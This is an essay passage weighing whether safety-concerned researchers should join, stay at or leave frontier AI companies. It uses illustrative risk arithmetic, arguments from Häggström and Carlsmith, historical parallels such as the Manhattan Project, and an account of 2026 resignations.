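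The marginal effect is twice the share because the nine-hour estimate assumed 5,000 researchers. Dividing the same 10 percent risk among 5,000 people also gives 160,000 each, but that match is an accident of the invented figures and disappears when the assumptions change. If others would have done 80 percent of a researcher's work, the marginal figure falls to 32,000, while the share stays the same. Parfit's example of the miners suggests using the marginal figure to decide whether to take a job. The share is a better guide to how much the staff have to answer for as a group.

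Multiplying by eight billion people scales up the benefits as much as the harms. A researcher with a 1-in-100 chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. The benefit is still five times the harm, as it was when both were tiny fractions of a percentage point. The arithmetic therefore refutes the claim "my part is negligible", but not the claim that a researcher does more good than harm.

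Sums like these are also open to doubt. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one technical product. He takes that figure seriously but doesn't conclude from it that the risk is forbidden, because philosophers have never agreed on how to treat tiny chances of enormous losses. The chance at issue here is larger, at 1 in 50,000. That is about a Swede's yearly chance of dying in a road accident, a risk Swedes take seriously enough to wear seat belts. A sceptic who dismisses small chances of doing harm must also dismiss the small chance of doing good on which the influence argument depends.

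Häggström refused when a reader of his blog asked for a calculation to support his double-digit estimates of the risk. He wrote that he could easily improvise one, but that the uncertainties were too great for it to provide any insight, so it would only be decoration. The same objection applies to the figures above if anyone uses them to estimate how many people a researcher will kill. It is safer to use them to check whether an argument treats its harms and benefits the same way.

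### How much good outweighs the harm?

If doing harm is worse than failing to do good, a small surplus of benefit isn't enough to justify the harm. A post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2013) gives the example of a bombing raid whose planners foresee civilian deaths but don't intend them. Most people who think there are moral limits on doing harm would not accept 100 civilian deaths to save 101 other civilians. The post applies the same reasoning to people who take a harmful job in finance or corporate law to give money away.

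80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises by default against taking a job that directly causes significant harm, even for the greater good. It allows exceptions in emergencies. The organization's impression of the philosophical literature is that many people would require the benefits to be about 100 times larger than the harms. People who care mostly about consequences might accept 10 times, while stricter moralists might want more than 1,000. If the harm is a side effect and not the means to the good result, two to five times may be enough.

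The table shows how much influence a researcher would need at each level, starting from the illustrative 0.002 points of added risk.

| Good required for each unit of harm | Chance of a one-point cut in risk, average researcher | Chance needed if 80 percent replaceable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| 10 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 250 |
| 100 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 25 |
| 1,000 | Not enough even if certain | 2 in 5 |

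Few people can meet the higher standards, because a field cannot remove more risk than there is. In a field of 5,000 where the total risk is 10 percentage points, at most about 500 average researchers could each do ten times as much good as harm, and at most about 50, or 1 percent of the field, could do a hundred times as much.

Whether the harm is a means or a side effect matters a great deal. The added risk here is a side effect, because making extinction more likely is not what gains anyone influence, and a safety-minded researcher would gladly earn colleagues' respect without bringing AGI any closer. But the work that earns this respect also speeds up the project, so the harm is almost unavoidable, and some moralists would see little difference between the two. On these figures, a range of five to ten seems about right for a capabilities post, though nobody could defend it with much precision.

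80,000 Hours also warns that these ratios assume the harms and benefits are certain, and that real cases call for much more caution. People who see unusually large benefits in a plan have probably overestimated them, because the plans that look best are often those whose estimates err most in their favour. 80,000 Hours advises particular care when the harm would bring the person influence, money or status. An AI job can bring all three. It adds that people who believed they were causing some harm for the greater good have a terrible record, and include many of the worst people in history.

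According to the guide, people who believe that only consequences matter would be overconfident to dismiss concerns about rights. It cites a survey of 931 professional philosophers in which fewer than a quarter accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. A researcher who thinks there is even a modest chance that the others are right has some reason to avoid a job that their theories might condemn. There is also a practical reason to consider those theories, because people who think a job is seriously wrong will be slower to cooperate with whoever takes it.

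The guide lists weapons development, George's line of work, among the jobs whose harms are probably too great, though 80,000 Hours admits that the list is guesswork. AI research is not on it. The guide's example of joining a harmful industry to improve it is a person who spends a year at a factory farm to expose how the animals live or to devise better rules for their treatment. This might be acceptable if the benefits were very large, and more so if the job did not involve harming the animals directly. The closest equivalent at an AI company is a safety or security post. A capabilities engineer who hopes to influence colleagues is more like someone whose main job is slaughtering animals but who also talks to coworkers about animal welfare.

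### Asking the passengers

Häggström's 2025 manuscript opens with a passenger riding in a taxi with two close family members. A bridge ahead begins to rise for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5 model. He accepts that a new model can do far more good than saving five minutes. But eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, nobody has reliable estimates of the probability of disaster, and the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people at risk.

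Some risks are too small to need permission, so there must be a limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this limit a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at a 2 percent chance that continued AI development leads to extinction. Häggström won't name his own limit, but he says that the current risk is far above it and that developers have to show that the danger is small before they release anything. He also warns against applying a limit to one product at a time, because if every new model carried a separate 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

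In medicine, permission means that each patient can refuse treatment. If each of eight billion people could veto an engineering project, nobody could build anything that affects the public, and Häggström accepts that this would have ruled out most of the technological progress that has made the world rich. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything less should not be called "informed consent", because some people could not opt out. Häggström therefore replaces the medical standard with collective, democratic consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he writes that nothing like this has happened.

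That is a demanding standard, since no electorate approved the internet in this way. American voters could not consent on behalf of Swedes, which may be why he also wants binding international agreements. Even so, the demand is more reasonable for AI than for most technologies, because few other industries have leaders who say publicly that their product might kill everyone.

A reader of Häggström's blog was willing to accept a 1 percent risk of extinction for what AI might do for people alive today. Häggström answered that somebody should at least ask people's permission "before we set the world on fire", and that only wishful thinking could produce a figure as low as 1 percent. The reader replied that a 99 percent chance of good lives lasting a thousand years was worth the risk, and that most decisions in history went ahead without a vote. The reader is surely right about history, but a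 person who would take the gamble can speak only for themselves, and everyone else would face the same risk.

### Does this condemn the defence of 2014?

The manuscript concludes that the leading companies' conduct is morally impermissible. In a blog post announcing it, Häggström (2025) called that conduct close to "a unilateral moral trespass against humanity". Six days earlier he had written that if Altman felt uneasy about his next machine, the right response was to refrain from building it.

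Häggström's own work in Gothenburg was very different, since it probably did almost nothing to hasten AGI. He had also long thought the critical transition was most likely decades away, as he explains in *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"*. His estimates began to shrink around 2019, but he didn't accept until early 2023 that it might be only years away. A researcher in 2014 who expected decades could reasonably assume that governments and voters would have a say before anyone built a dangerous machine.

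The manuscript criticises the reasoning more severely than the research. In 2014, Häggström treated a favourable balance of effects as enough, but in 2025 he also asked who had agreed to the risk. He lists some likely motives for the companies' behaviour, including the beliefs that someone else will build it if they don't and that it is important for humanity that their own company gets there first. He accepts these as explanations but adds that an explanation "is not automatically an excuse". The influence argument isn't on his list, but it closely resembles the second motive because both assume that the work will turn out better if the right people do it.

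Häggström seems never to have commented directly on his 2014 defence, which the manuscript does not mention. The nearest thing to a comment is a March 2023 blog post in which Häggström (2023) translated a passage from a 2021 Swedish book, apparently his own *Tänkande maskiner*, and called it "misguided". The passage advised frightened readers not to call for a halt to AI development, because a halt was unrealistic and the whole world would oppose them. It advised them instead to accept that development would continue and look for ways to influence its direction. This advice is about campaigning rather than taking a job, but much like the influence argument, it assumes that development cannot realistically be stopped. Someone who now thinks the advice misguided has less reason to join the field in order to steer it.

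More recently, Häggström has also extended the blame beyond chief executives. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026), he objects that eight billion people face annihilation because "a few thousand AI developers in Northern California" will not restrain themselves, a description that covers worried engineers as well as enthusiastic ones. He also insists that people can still choose not to build superintelligence, since it does not yet exist.

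### Reducing a wrong from within

One reply to the objection from consent is that the risk exists anyway. The taxi driver has already decided to jump, and no passenger can get out. Nobody would object to a passenger who tries to talk the driver out of it or tightens everyone's seat belts. A safety researcher who does not speed up AGI development is in roughly that position. But the influence argument is also meant to justify pressing the accelerator a little so that the driver will respect the passenger's opinion about braking, and the fact that the car was already moving does not excuse making it go faster.

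Even so, the passengers might agree, because everyone in the car is safer if the person in front really does make a crash less likely overall. With extinction, the same people bear the added risk and gain from the reduction, so each of them would have a selfish reason to accept the exchange. The usual examples of forbidden harm make one person worse off for other people's benefit, as when a surgeon kills one patient and uses the organs to save five others. This difference is a good argument for asking for a surplus of two or five instead of 100.

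The argument has limits, though. Having a reason to accept the deal does not mean the passengers have accepted it, and they would want to hear about the other options first. Many would prefer the person in front to argue without touching the accelerator, as a researcher can do by working on the control problem directly. They might also want an independent estimate of the benefit, because the driver pays the person offering the deal.

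Carlsmith defends a broader version of the reply. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading company can do things that others cannot, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, setting good industry standards and supporting the right laws. But his decision does not depend on this, because he thinks a person may work for an institution that is harmful on balance if their own work there does good.

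He starts from a presumption against such jobs. A new employee usually strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful one should expect to do harm, though that expectation can be wrong if their own work counteracts that harm. He adds that even if the job does good overall, taking it may break a moral rule or be the wrong policy for everyone in a similar position to follow. He does not work through these problems in detail, and relies mainly on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to work on safety at AI companies, giving Hubinger and his Anthropic colleague Ethan Perez as examples.

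This argument is modest, and persuasive within its limits. It would be strange if nobody could rightly work on fire safety in a dangerous factory. But intuitions about friends and future colleagues are not very reliable evidence. Carlsmith's examples are also all people who do safety work, so they are no evidence that someone may train more powerful models in the hope of influencing coworkers.

Carlsmith also accepts much of the objection from consent. He writes that private companies should not have the power to endanger everyone alive, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company, Anthropic included, try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. In his view, the only viable justification for trying is that somebody else may build it anyway. He warns that people can abuse this justification, for instance when their real motive is to be part of the action.

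His position is consistent as long as he supports efforts to take that power away from his own employer, which he says he does. Other researchers can also do something about the missing consent. If they believe that their company has no right to gamble with everyone's lives, they can support laws that would stop it and say so under their own names. They can also refuse tasks whose main effect is to raise the stakes, though a capabilities engineer who refused all such tasks would have very little work left.

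## Refusing, staying and leaving compared

An engineer who has to refuse most of the work might do better to resign, or never to have joined. The argument for influence from inside holds only if staying does more good than either option. Comparing these choices one person at a time can mislead, because the arguments for refusing are public and the people they persuade have a lot in common. A warning that keeps one worried engineer away will probably keep many others away too.

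### A request to stop

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted a short *Request* on LessWrong asking people to stop advancing AI capabilities, work he called "highly anti-social". He believes humanity has to build AGI eventually, so he did not ask for a permanent stop, but he expects everyone to die if AGI comes before researchers understand what they are doing. He suggested that in the meantime people who enjoy such work could study why modern AI works so well, ideally with others who promise not to use the findings to build stronger models.

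Soares limited the request to people who push the frontier directly and deliberately. He exempted alignment researchers who speed up AI as a regrettable side effect. A worried capabilities engineer may regret the speedup just as sincerely, but the request still seems to apply, because the engineer's job is to make models stronger and any influence on the field is a side effect. One reader complained that anyone could claim the exemption. Another agreed that it offered "a handy rationalization" but thought the request would still have a substantial effect.

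Refusing is harder for people with few other options. A reader who was struggling to find a safety job outside the United States asked whether front-end work at OpenAI would count as advancing capabilities. Someone advised them to build applications with existing models, but not to take even a front-end job at a company that advances the frontier. Another reader wanted alignment organisations to hire more people than they needed, just to keep them out of capabilities research. Someone objected that people would then move towards capabilities work to get an alignment job offer.

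### When the careful people leave

*Devil's Advocate*, a reply to Soares on the same forum, accepts that the work is dangerous but argues that the effect of warning people against it depends on how many are able to do it. If there are few, losing some slows the field, and progress may stop if the field falls below a critical mass. If the field already has enough people, it carries on, and the warning mainly removes those conscientious enough to heed it, which is a form of adverse selection. The writer thought AI already had enough people, and encouraged thoughtful people to consider joining the strongest teams.

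Suppose 300 of a field's 1,000 researchers are concerned and all of them leave. If nobody takes their posts, the workforce falls by 30 percent. If others fill every post, the pace is unchanged and no concerned person remains. The table adds two cases in between and assumes, as before, that the field is five years from AGI and that each year of delay cuts the risk by 2 percentage points.

| Posts that others fill | Researchers left | Delay to AGI | Cut in risk |
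|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 2.1 years | 4.3 points |
| Half | 850 | 11 months | 1.8 points |
| 80 percent | 940 | 4 months | 0.6 points |
| All | 1,000 | None | None |

Staying is better if the 300 together could have cut the risk by more than the figure in the last column. A cut of 0.6 points seems possible for a group that size, but the record of staff influence so far doesn't support a cut of 4.3 points.

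The delay caused by a mass departure therefore depends mainly on how quickly employers could find equally good replacements. Senior researchers are scarce, so many of their posts would stay empty for some time. But AI agents can now do part of the missing work, and losing people slows a company less if it is short of computing power. As agents improve, a mass departure would probably cause less delay each year.

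Where the 300 go next could matter more than who replaces them. If 100 people already work on the control problem and the 300 join them, Häggström's ratio of control research to AGI research quadruples, even if others fill all the posts they left. That would take 300 funded jobs and a lot of computing power, which are unlikely to become available immediately. Still, anyone who says that leaving only removes conscientious people from AGI research has to assume that those people do nothing useful afterwards.

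A commenter on *Devil's Advocate* argued that losing conscientious staff does no harm, because conscientiousness doesn't help anyone produce aligned AI. In the commenter's view, it only makes people more willing not to build AI at all, which they can't do while working at a company that exists to build it. This is roughly right about an engineer who does every task the company sets, but too strong as a general claim. Concerned staff helped write the rule that OpenAI applied to its Astra model in 2026, and less worried staff might not have written one.

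If only some of the concerned people leave, the result could be worse than if all of them left or all stayed. If 100 of the 300 leave and others fill their posts, AGI arrives no later, and the concerned share falls from 30 to 20 percent. In Centola's naming experiment, that drop would have put the minority below the tipping point. A few resignations could likewise prevent a group that was close to changing its company's norms from doing so.

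OpenAI has already gone through something like a partial departure. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left (Nolan, 2025). Some departures led to others. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for AGI, resigned that October, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Rosie Campbell then left, writing that she could pursue safe AGI "more effectively externally" (TweakTown, *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*). OpenAI kept building stronger models throughout. But most of these people worked on safety, so the company lost staff who were concerned about risk without losing much of the labour that makes models stronger. Their departures therefore provide little evidence of what would happen if 300 capabilities engineers left.

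### Why safety advocates did not fight the companies

A year before Soares's request, Scott Alexander asked why people who feared AI got on so well with the companies building it. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he compared this to Exxon and Greenpeace going to the same parties. His explanation applies adverse selection to whole companies. A campaign to shame AI companies would do most harm to those capable of shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders slowed down or their employees quit, companies like Facebook that cared less about safety would take the lead.

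Alexander asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. If each year of delay is worth 2 points, OpenAI would have to be at least eight points safer than Facebook to make its arriving four years earlier the better outcome. Alexander stressed that he had made up the dates. He wrote that if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might allow a revolution in alignment that even sceptics would notice.

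He also thought that safety advocates would lose a useful alliance. The companies funded good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Hostility might make AI researchers see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, which would make it harder to recruit them to safety research. This was a strong argument in 2022, but the alliance has since proved less reliable than it looked. The Next Web lists three safety teams that OpenAI disbanded between May 2024 and February 2026. The last of them, Mission Alignment, had existed for 16 months.

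Katja Grace replied in December 2022 with AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She thought the people around her were wrong to be so uninterested in slowing AI, and pointed out that societies already hold back many technologies that somebody would profit from. A second reply, AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, explains the friendliness more simply. Researchers on both sides want a technological utopia and see AI as the best way to build it, whereas environmentalists and oil companies share no such goal. If that is right, some of the strategic reasons for not opposing the companies may have come after the friendships.

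### If everyone concerned reasons alike

An engineer might accept that one resignation changes almost nothing and still think it right to resign, because everyone in the same position ought to. One version of this argument relies on correlated choices, which are decisions that tend to match because the people making them think alike. If 300 people will all follow the same reasoning, each is in effect choosing for the whole group.

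Carlsmith considers this argument as it applies to a company. In this version, the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma that everyone should coordinate to avoid, so Anthropic should act as it wants every competitor to act and drop out. He answers that some competitors have said they will go ahead whatever anyone else does. Their choices don't depend on the kind of reasoning Anthropic follows, so Anthropic dropping out would not mean that they drop out too. He admits that, under some decision theories, it might be right for a company to follow the policy these competitors would adopt if they had better values, but he finds that less natural.

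That answer works better for Anthropic than for its employees. Some of Anthropic's competitors reject its whole view of the danger, but the concerned engineers at the leading companies have read the same arguments, often know one another, and weigh the same considerations when deciding whether to stay. Their choices are likely to be correlated even if their employers' choices aren't.

Correlation multiplies both the influence of those who stay and the delay from those who leave, so it changes the answer only if one effect grows faster than the other as the group gets larger. In the example, a single departure from an unfilled post delays AGI by 1.8 days, and 300 departures delay it by 2.1 years, about 1.4 times as much per person. Influence probably grows more slowly than numbers, since colleagues who have heard an argument from twenty people learn little from the twenty-first. Thinking as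 a group therefore makes leaving look somewhat better than thinking alone does, unless the group is close to a tipping point.

A shared policy can also vary by job. If every worried capabilities engineer left and every worried alignment or security researcher stayed, the companies would lose labour that makes models stronger and keep most of the people who check them. That seems better than everyone leaving or everyone staying.

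Engineers could coordinate a refusal instead of relying on colleagues happening to think alike. Their pledge to stop work on a particular training run could take effect only if, say, 200 colleagues signed too. Nobody would risk their career on a refusal too small to matter, and management would know that the threat was real. OpenAI's staff showed how quickly a credible threat to leave can work when they used one to bring back Altman in 2023. Nobody has yet organised a comparable refusal over safety at a frontier company, and the July 2026 letter made no such threat.

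### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who might have complained most effectively had switched to trucks, and the railways could survive the lost business. Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organisation can lose its best critics without suffering enough to improve. *Devil's Advocate* makes much the same point about AI companies.

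Unlike Nigeria's railways, frontier companies need the people who might leave. The threat of leaving makes voice stronger, and an employee who managers know will never resign has little to bargain with. But managers can also make dissent harmless by giving it a regular place. Hirschman observed that this sometimes happened to officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Their colleagues felt better for having heard them out, but discounted their objections because everyone knew in advance what they would say. A safety team that objects before every launch but never stops one risks being discounted in the same way.

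Hirschman also saw that some organisations produce harms that nobody can escape by resigning. A customer who gives up on the railway no longer has to put up with it, but an engineer who leaves an AI company remains exposed to whatever it builds. In such cases, as the organisation gets worse, people inside can become more convinced that they must stay to prevent the worst. This is a serious trap for a safety-minded engineer, who may take evidence that influence from inside is failing as a reason to continue.

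### Objecting to the atomic bomb

People made each of these choices about the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He believed that if Germany built a bomb, only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. Late that year the head of the British scientists told him that Germany had abandoned its programme. Rotblat concluded that he no longer had a reason to be there and left on Christmas Eve.

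Security officers suspected Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell colleagues why he was leaving the bomb project. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he wrote that many of those who stayed were curious to see whether the theory would work, and that some put off the moral question until after the test. His departure did not noticeably delay the bomb, and because his reasons were secret, it could not persuade others to follow. It did leave him free to campaign against nuclear weapons for decades, work for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

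Other scientists stayed and objected. On 11 June 1945 seven members of the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, signed a report urging the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island, and predicted an arms race if the United States used it by surprise. According to later accounts, Franck had joined in 1942 on condition that he could present his views on the bomb's use to senior officials. The report reached the War Department, but a panel of leading project scientists advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

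Leo Szilard, who helped to start the American programme and signed the Franck Report, then organised a petition to President Truman. The 70 signatories of the final version, dated 17 July, asked him not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its terms for Japan and Japan had refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition until 1 August, five days before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima, and Truman probably never saw it.

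Neither leaving nor objecting changed how the government used the bomb. The Chicago scientists had access and a specific proposal, but by then their laboratory had finished most of its own work, so they had little labour left to withhold. Their status gave them more influence after the war, when scientists from the project helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control. Similarly, if AI agents take over more of the research, AI researchers will have less labour to withhold in the last years before AGI than they have now.

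Rotblat's example is also hard to copy, because he learned that the danger which had brought him to Los Alamos did not exist. The rivals that AI companies fear do exist, so an engineer who joined to keep a careless competitor from winning can't expect a similarly clear answer. The engineer can still check whether the fear is exaggerated. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon described "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" at Anthropic, which he thought could help justify pressing on.

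### Three resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, whose work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He announced his resignation on 9 February 2026 in a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. According to Digital Watch's *AI safety leader quits Anthropic with global risk warning*, he also praised his time at the company. His letter got about a million views in two days. Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt training the same month, so there is no sign that his leaving made it more cautious.

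Other people who left that winter had narrower complaints. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising. Caitlin Kalinowski left the same company in March over its contract with the Pentagon (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*). Specific objections like these are easier for an employer to answer and for outsiders to check.

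Jacob Coxon, 27, left Anthropic in September after three years training models there and at OpenAI, and said he was leaving the industry. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. Nolan quotes him asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

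His post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that within about 48 hours, Republican Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Huamani (2026) in *'Gambling with our lives'*. No law had followed by early December, and the resignation probably had little influence on Amodei's call for a slowdown that month. Most of its measurable effect was therefore to draw attention.

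David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years there, having led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants. Yicai's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026) adds that he saw the problem in the company's culture as well as its rules.

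OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. The release reviews it described in November are the kind of change Robinson wanted, but OpenAI had proposed safety cases before his essay appeared, so the essay is unlikely to have been the main cause. He may have argued for such changes before he left, but outsiders could not have seen this.

### How much being inside adds to a warning

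Insiders know things that outsiders don't. Axios argued that it would be "reckless" to ignore AI company staff, given that they see models before the public does. Insider experience also helps people get access to lawmakers. In September 2024, at a Senate subcommittee hearing on insiders' perspectives, William Saunders testified about his three years on OpenAI's technical staff (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

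The resignations of 2026 fit this explanation only partly. Robinson's warning relied heavily on what he had seen inside OpenAI as it prepared a dozen launches, while Coxon's relied much less on inside knowledge. Fortune criticized Coxon for naming no problematic leaders and proposing no legislation, and quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who objected that he gave no specific instances of negligence for anyone to correct. His most useful evidence may have been his colleagues' agreement, which an outsider making the same claims could hardly have drawn. Hubinger and Marks confirmed much of what he wrote, and Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called it "broadly accurate".

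The audience for a resignation was a poor guide to the expertise of the person resigning. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, got 6.1 million views for his resignation post in 2024, and Sharma, the head of a research team, got about a sixth of that. Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for four months, reached at least sixteen times as many people as Leike. Lichtenberg attributes this largely to timing, because voters had turned against data centres over the previous months and were ready to hear bad news about AI. He adds that a cascade of attention can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so a large audience isn't evidence that a warning is right.

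Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made it harder to dismiss him as a salesman, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the shares is better evidence that he was sincere than that his forecast was right. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, but his warnings carried great weight mainly because he had helped to invent the technology.

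None of this gives a newcomer much reason to join in order to warn the public later. An average researcher who spent three years in the illustrative field of 5,000 would bring AGI about five hours closer and add 0.0012 points of risk. If one in a thousand of those who join hoping to warn the public eventually gives a warning that the world notices, each such warning would have to cut the risk by 1.2 points to offset the work of all thousand. Coxon's warning may have done that, but nobody could have planned for public opinion to turn when it did. Later warnings will probably do less, as audiences get used to them.

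Planning the resignation before joining would also make it less persuasive, because a resignation persuades partly by showing that someone who believed in the company has changed their mind. A researcher who joined expecting to denounce the company shows no such change, and critics would soon find out. Someone who is already inside has already done the work and gained the credibility, so they have good reason to use it, whether by leaving, as Coxon did, or by staying and confirming a colleague's warning, as Hubinger did.

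### Working on the problem from outside

People worried about AGI can also work on policy, test models for independent organisations or campaign for capability restraint. This work speeds up AGI research little or not at all, so it has less harm to offset. Suppose an outside evaluator has a 1-in-1,000 chance of cutting the risk by one point. An average researcher who adds 0.002 points of risk by joining a company would need about a 1-in-330 chance of making the same cut to do as well. If others would have done 80 percent of the researcher's work anyway, a chance of about 1 in 710 would be enough. But outside jobs also have other applicants, and an evaluator who is easy to replace achieves less than calculated here.

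The case for working outside a company is strongest when the goal is capability restraint. A company has an interest in resisting limits on itself, and its employees can't lobby against it as freely as outsiders can. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important but is not convinced that outsiders always do more for it, since much of the good he expects from a leading company would itself promote restraint. He also thinks that a slowdown achieves little unless somebody uses the time to make AI safe. This is a fair defence of alignment and evaluation work inside a company, but not of capabilities engineering, which uses up the time that a slowdown would gain.

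Policy work used to be a weak alternative. When Alexander asked AI policy specialists for their plan in 2022, they tended to say that somebody else was working on it or that it might be secret. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field chose to work quietly, which left room for industry lobbyists and populist politicians to shape the debate. After Coxon's resignation, senators from both parties were ready to talk about extinction, and somebody will have to turn that interest into effective laws. People who can draft legislation or organise voters are probably more useful now than when Häggström wrote his post, and they can do this work without a job at an AI company.

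Independent evaluators face a harder problem, since companies decide what outsiders may see. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini considered founding a non-profit or becoming a professor before he joined Anthropic in 2025. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explains that inside a company he could influence the design of frontier models before their release, and that he was better at technical work than at advising others. Someone with those skills might well do less good by staying outside. Laws guaranteeing evaluators early access would remove much of that difference, which is one reason policy and evaluation work are more useful together than alone.

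The claim that no other option does more good than working at a lab is most plausible for people like Carlini, whose safety research depends on access to unreleased models. It is weakest for capabilities engineers, because most of them could get other well-paid work, and many have the skills for control research or evaluation. A junior applicant's best excuse is the shortage of paid safety jobs, but that shortage justifies working on ordinary software as much as it justifies training a frontier model.

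### Setting conditions for leaving

Someone who does join can guard against Hirschman's trap by deciding beforehand what would make them leave. Carlini committed to one year at Anthropic. He preferred the job partly because he could easily reverse the decision. He could leave after two months and hurt only himself, whereas a non-profit would have needed him for two or three years. He doubted that AGI would arrive within two or three years, but wrote that if it looked possible after his first year, he should completely reconsider his decision. That is better than most people manage, but it leaves open whether rapid progress might be a reason to stop helping or to stay close to the models.

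Carlsmith says that he would leave if he concluded that working at Anthropic was a mistake, and thinks the most likely reason would be a better opportunity elsewhere. When asked at what level of capability an AI company should stop, Karnofsky declined to name one. He said he would want no part of it if a very powerful system showed clear signs of malign intent. In less clear cases, his answer would depend on what stopping could achieve. These views are sensible, but whoever applies them will have spent years in the job by then, which may affect their judgment.

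More useful conditions refer to something that a friend could check. For a capabilities engineer they might include:

- By the end of the second year, the engineer cannot name a decision about safety that would have gone differently without them.
- The company abandons a particular promise that the engineer relied on when joining, whatever reason it gives.
- The engineer's reason for helping to race no longer holds, for example because rivals have agreed to a slowdown that outsiders can verify.
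- Managers assign the engineer to a project that they had decided beforehand not to work on.
- The company stops the engineer from warning the public about general dangers.

The condition about influence matters most, because an engineer can always hope for more influence next year. Suppose a newcomer has a 20 percent chance of being in a position to change safety decisions, and that anyone in such a position has a 50 percent chance each year of visibly doing so. After two years without a visible result, the chance that the newcomer is in such a position falls to about 6 percent. That may be too low to justify staying, even if the plan looked worthwhile at the start.

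The engineer should give the list to someone outside the industry and agree on a date to review it together. The list should also include a plan for what the engineer will do next, and the engineer should have enough savings to carry it out before the shares vest. An engineer who leaves OpenAI over safety for the same job at a rival changes which company gets the work, but AGI still arrives at about the same time.
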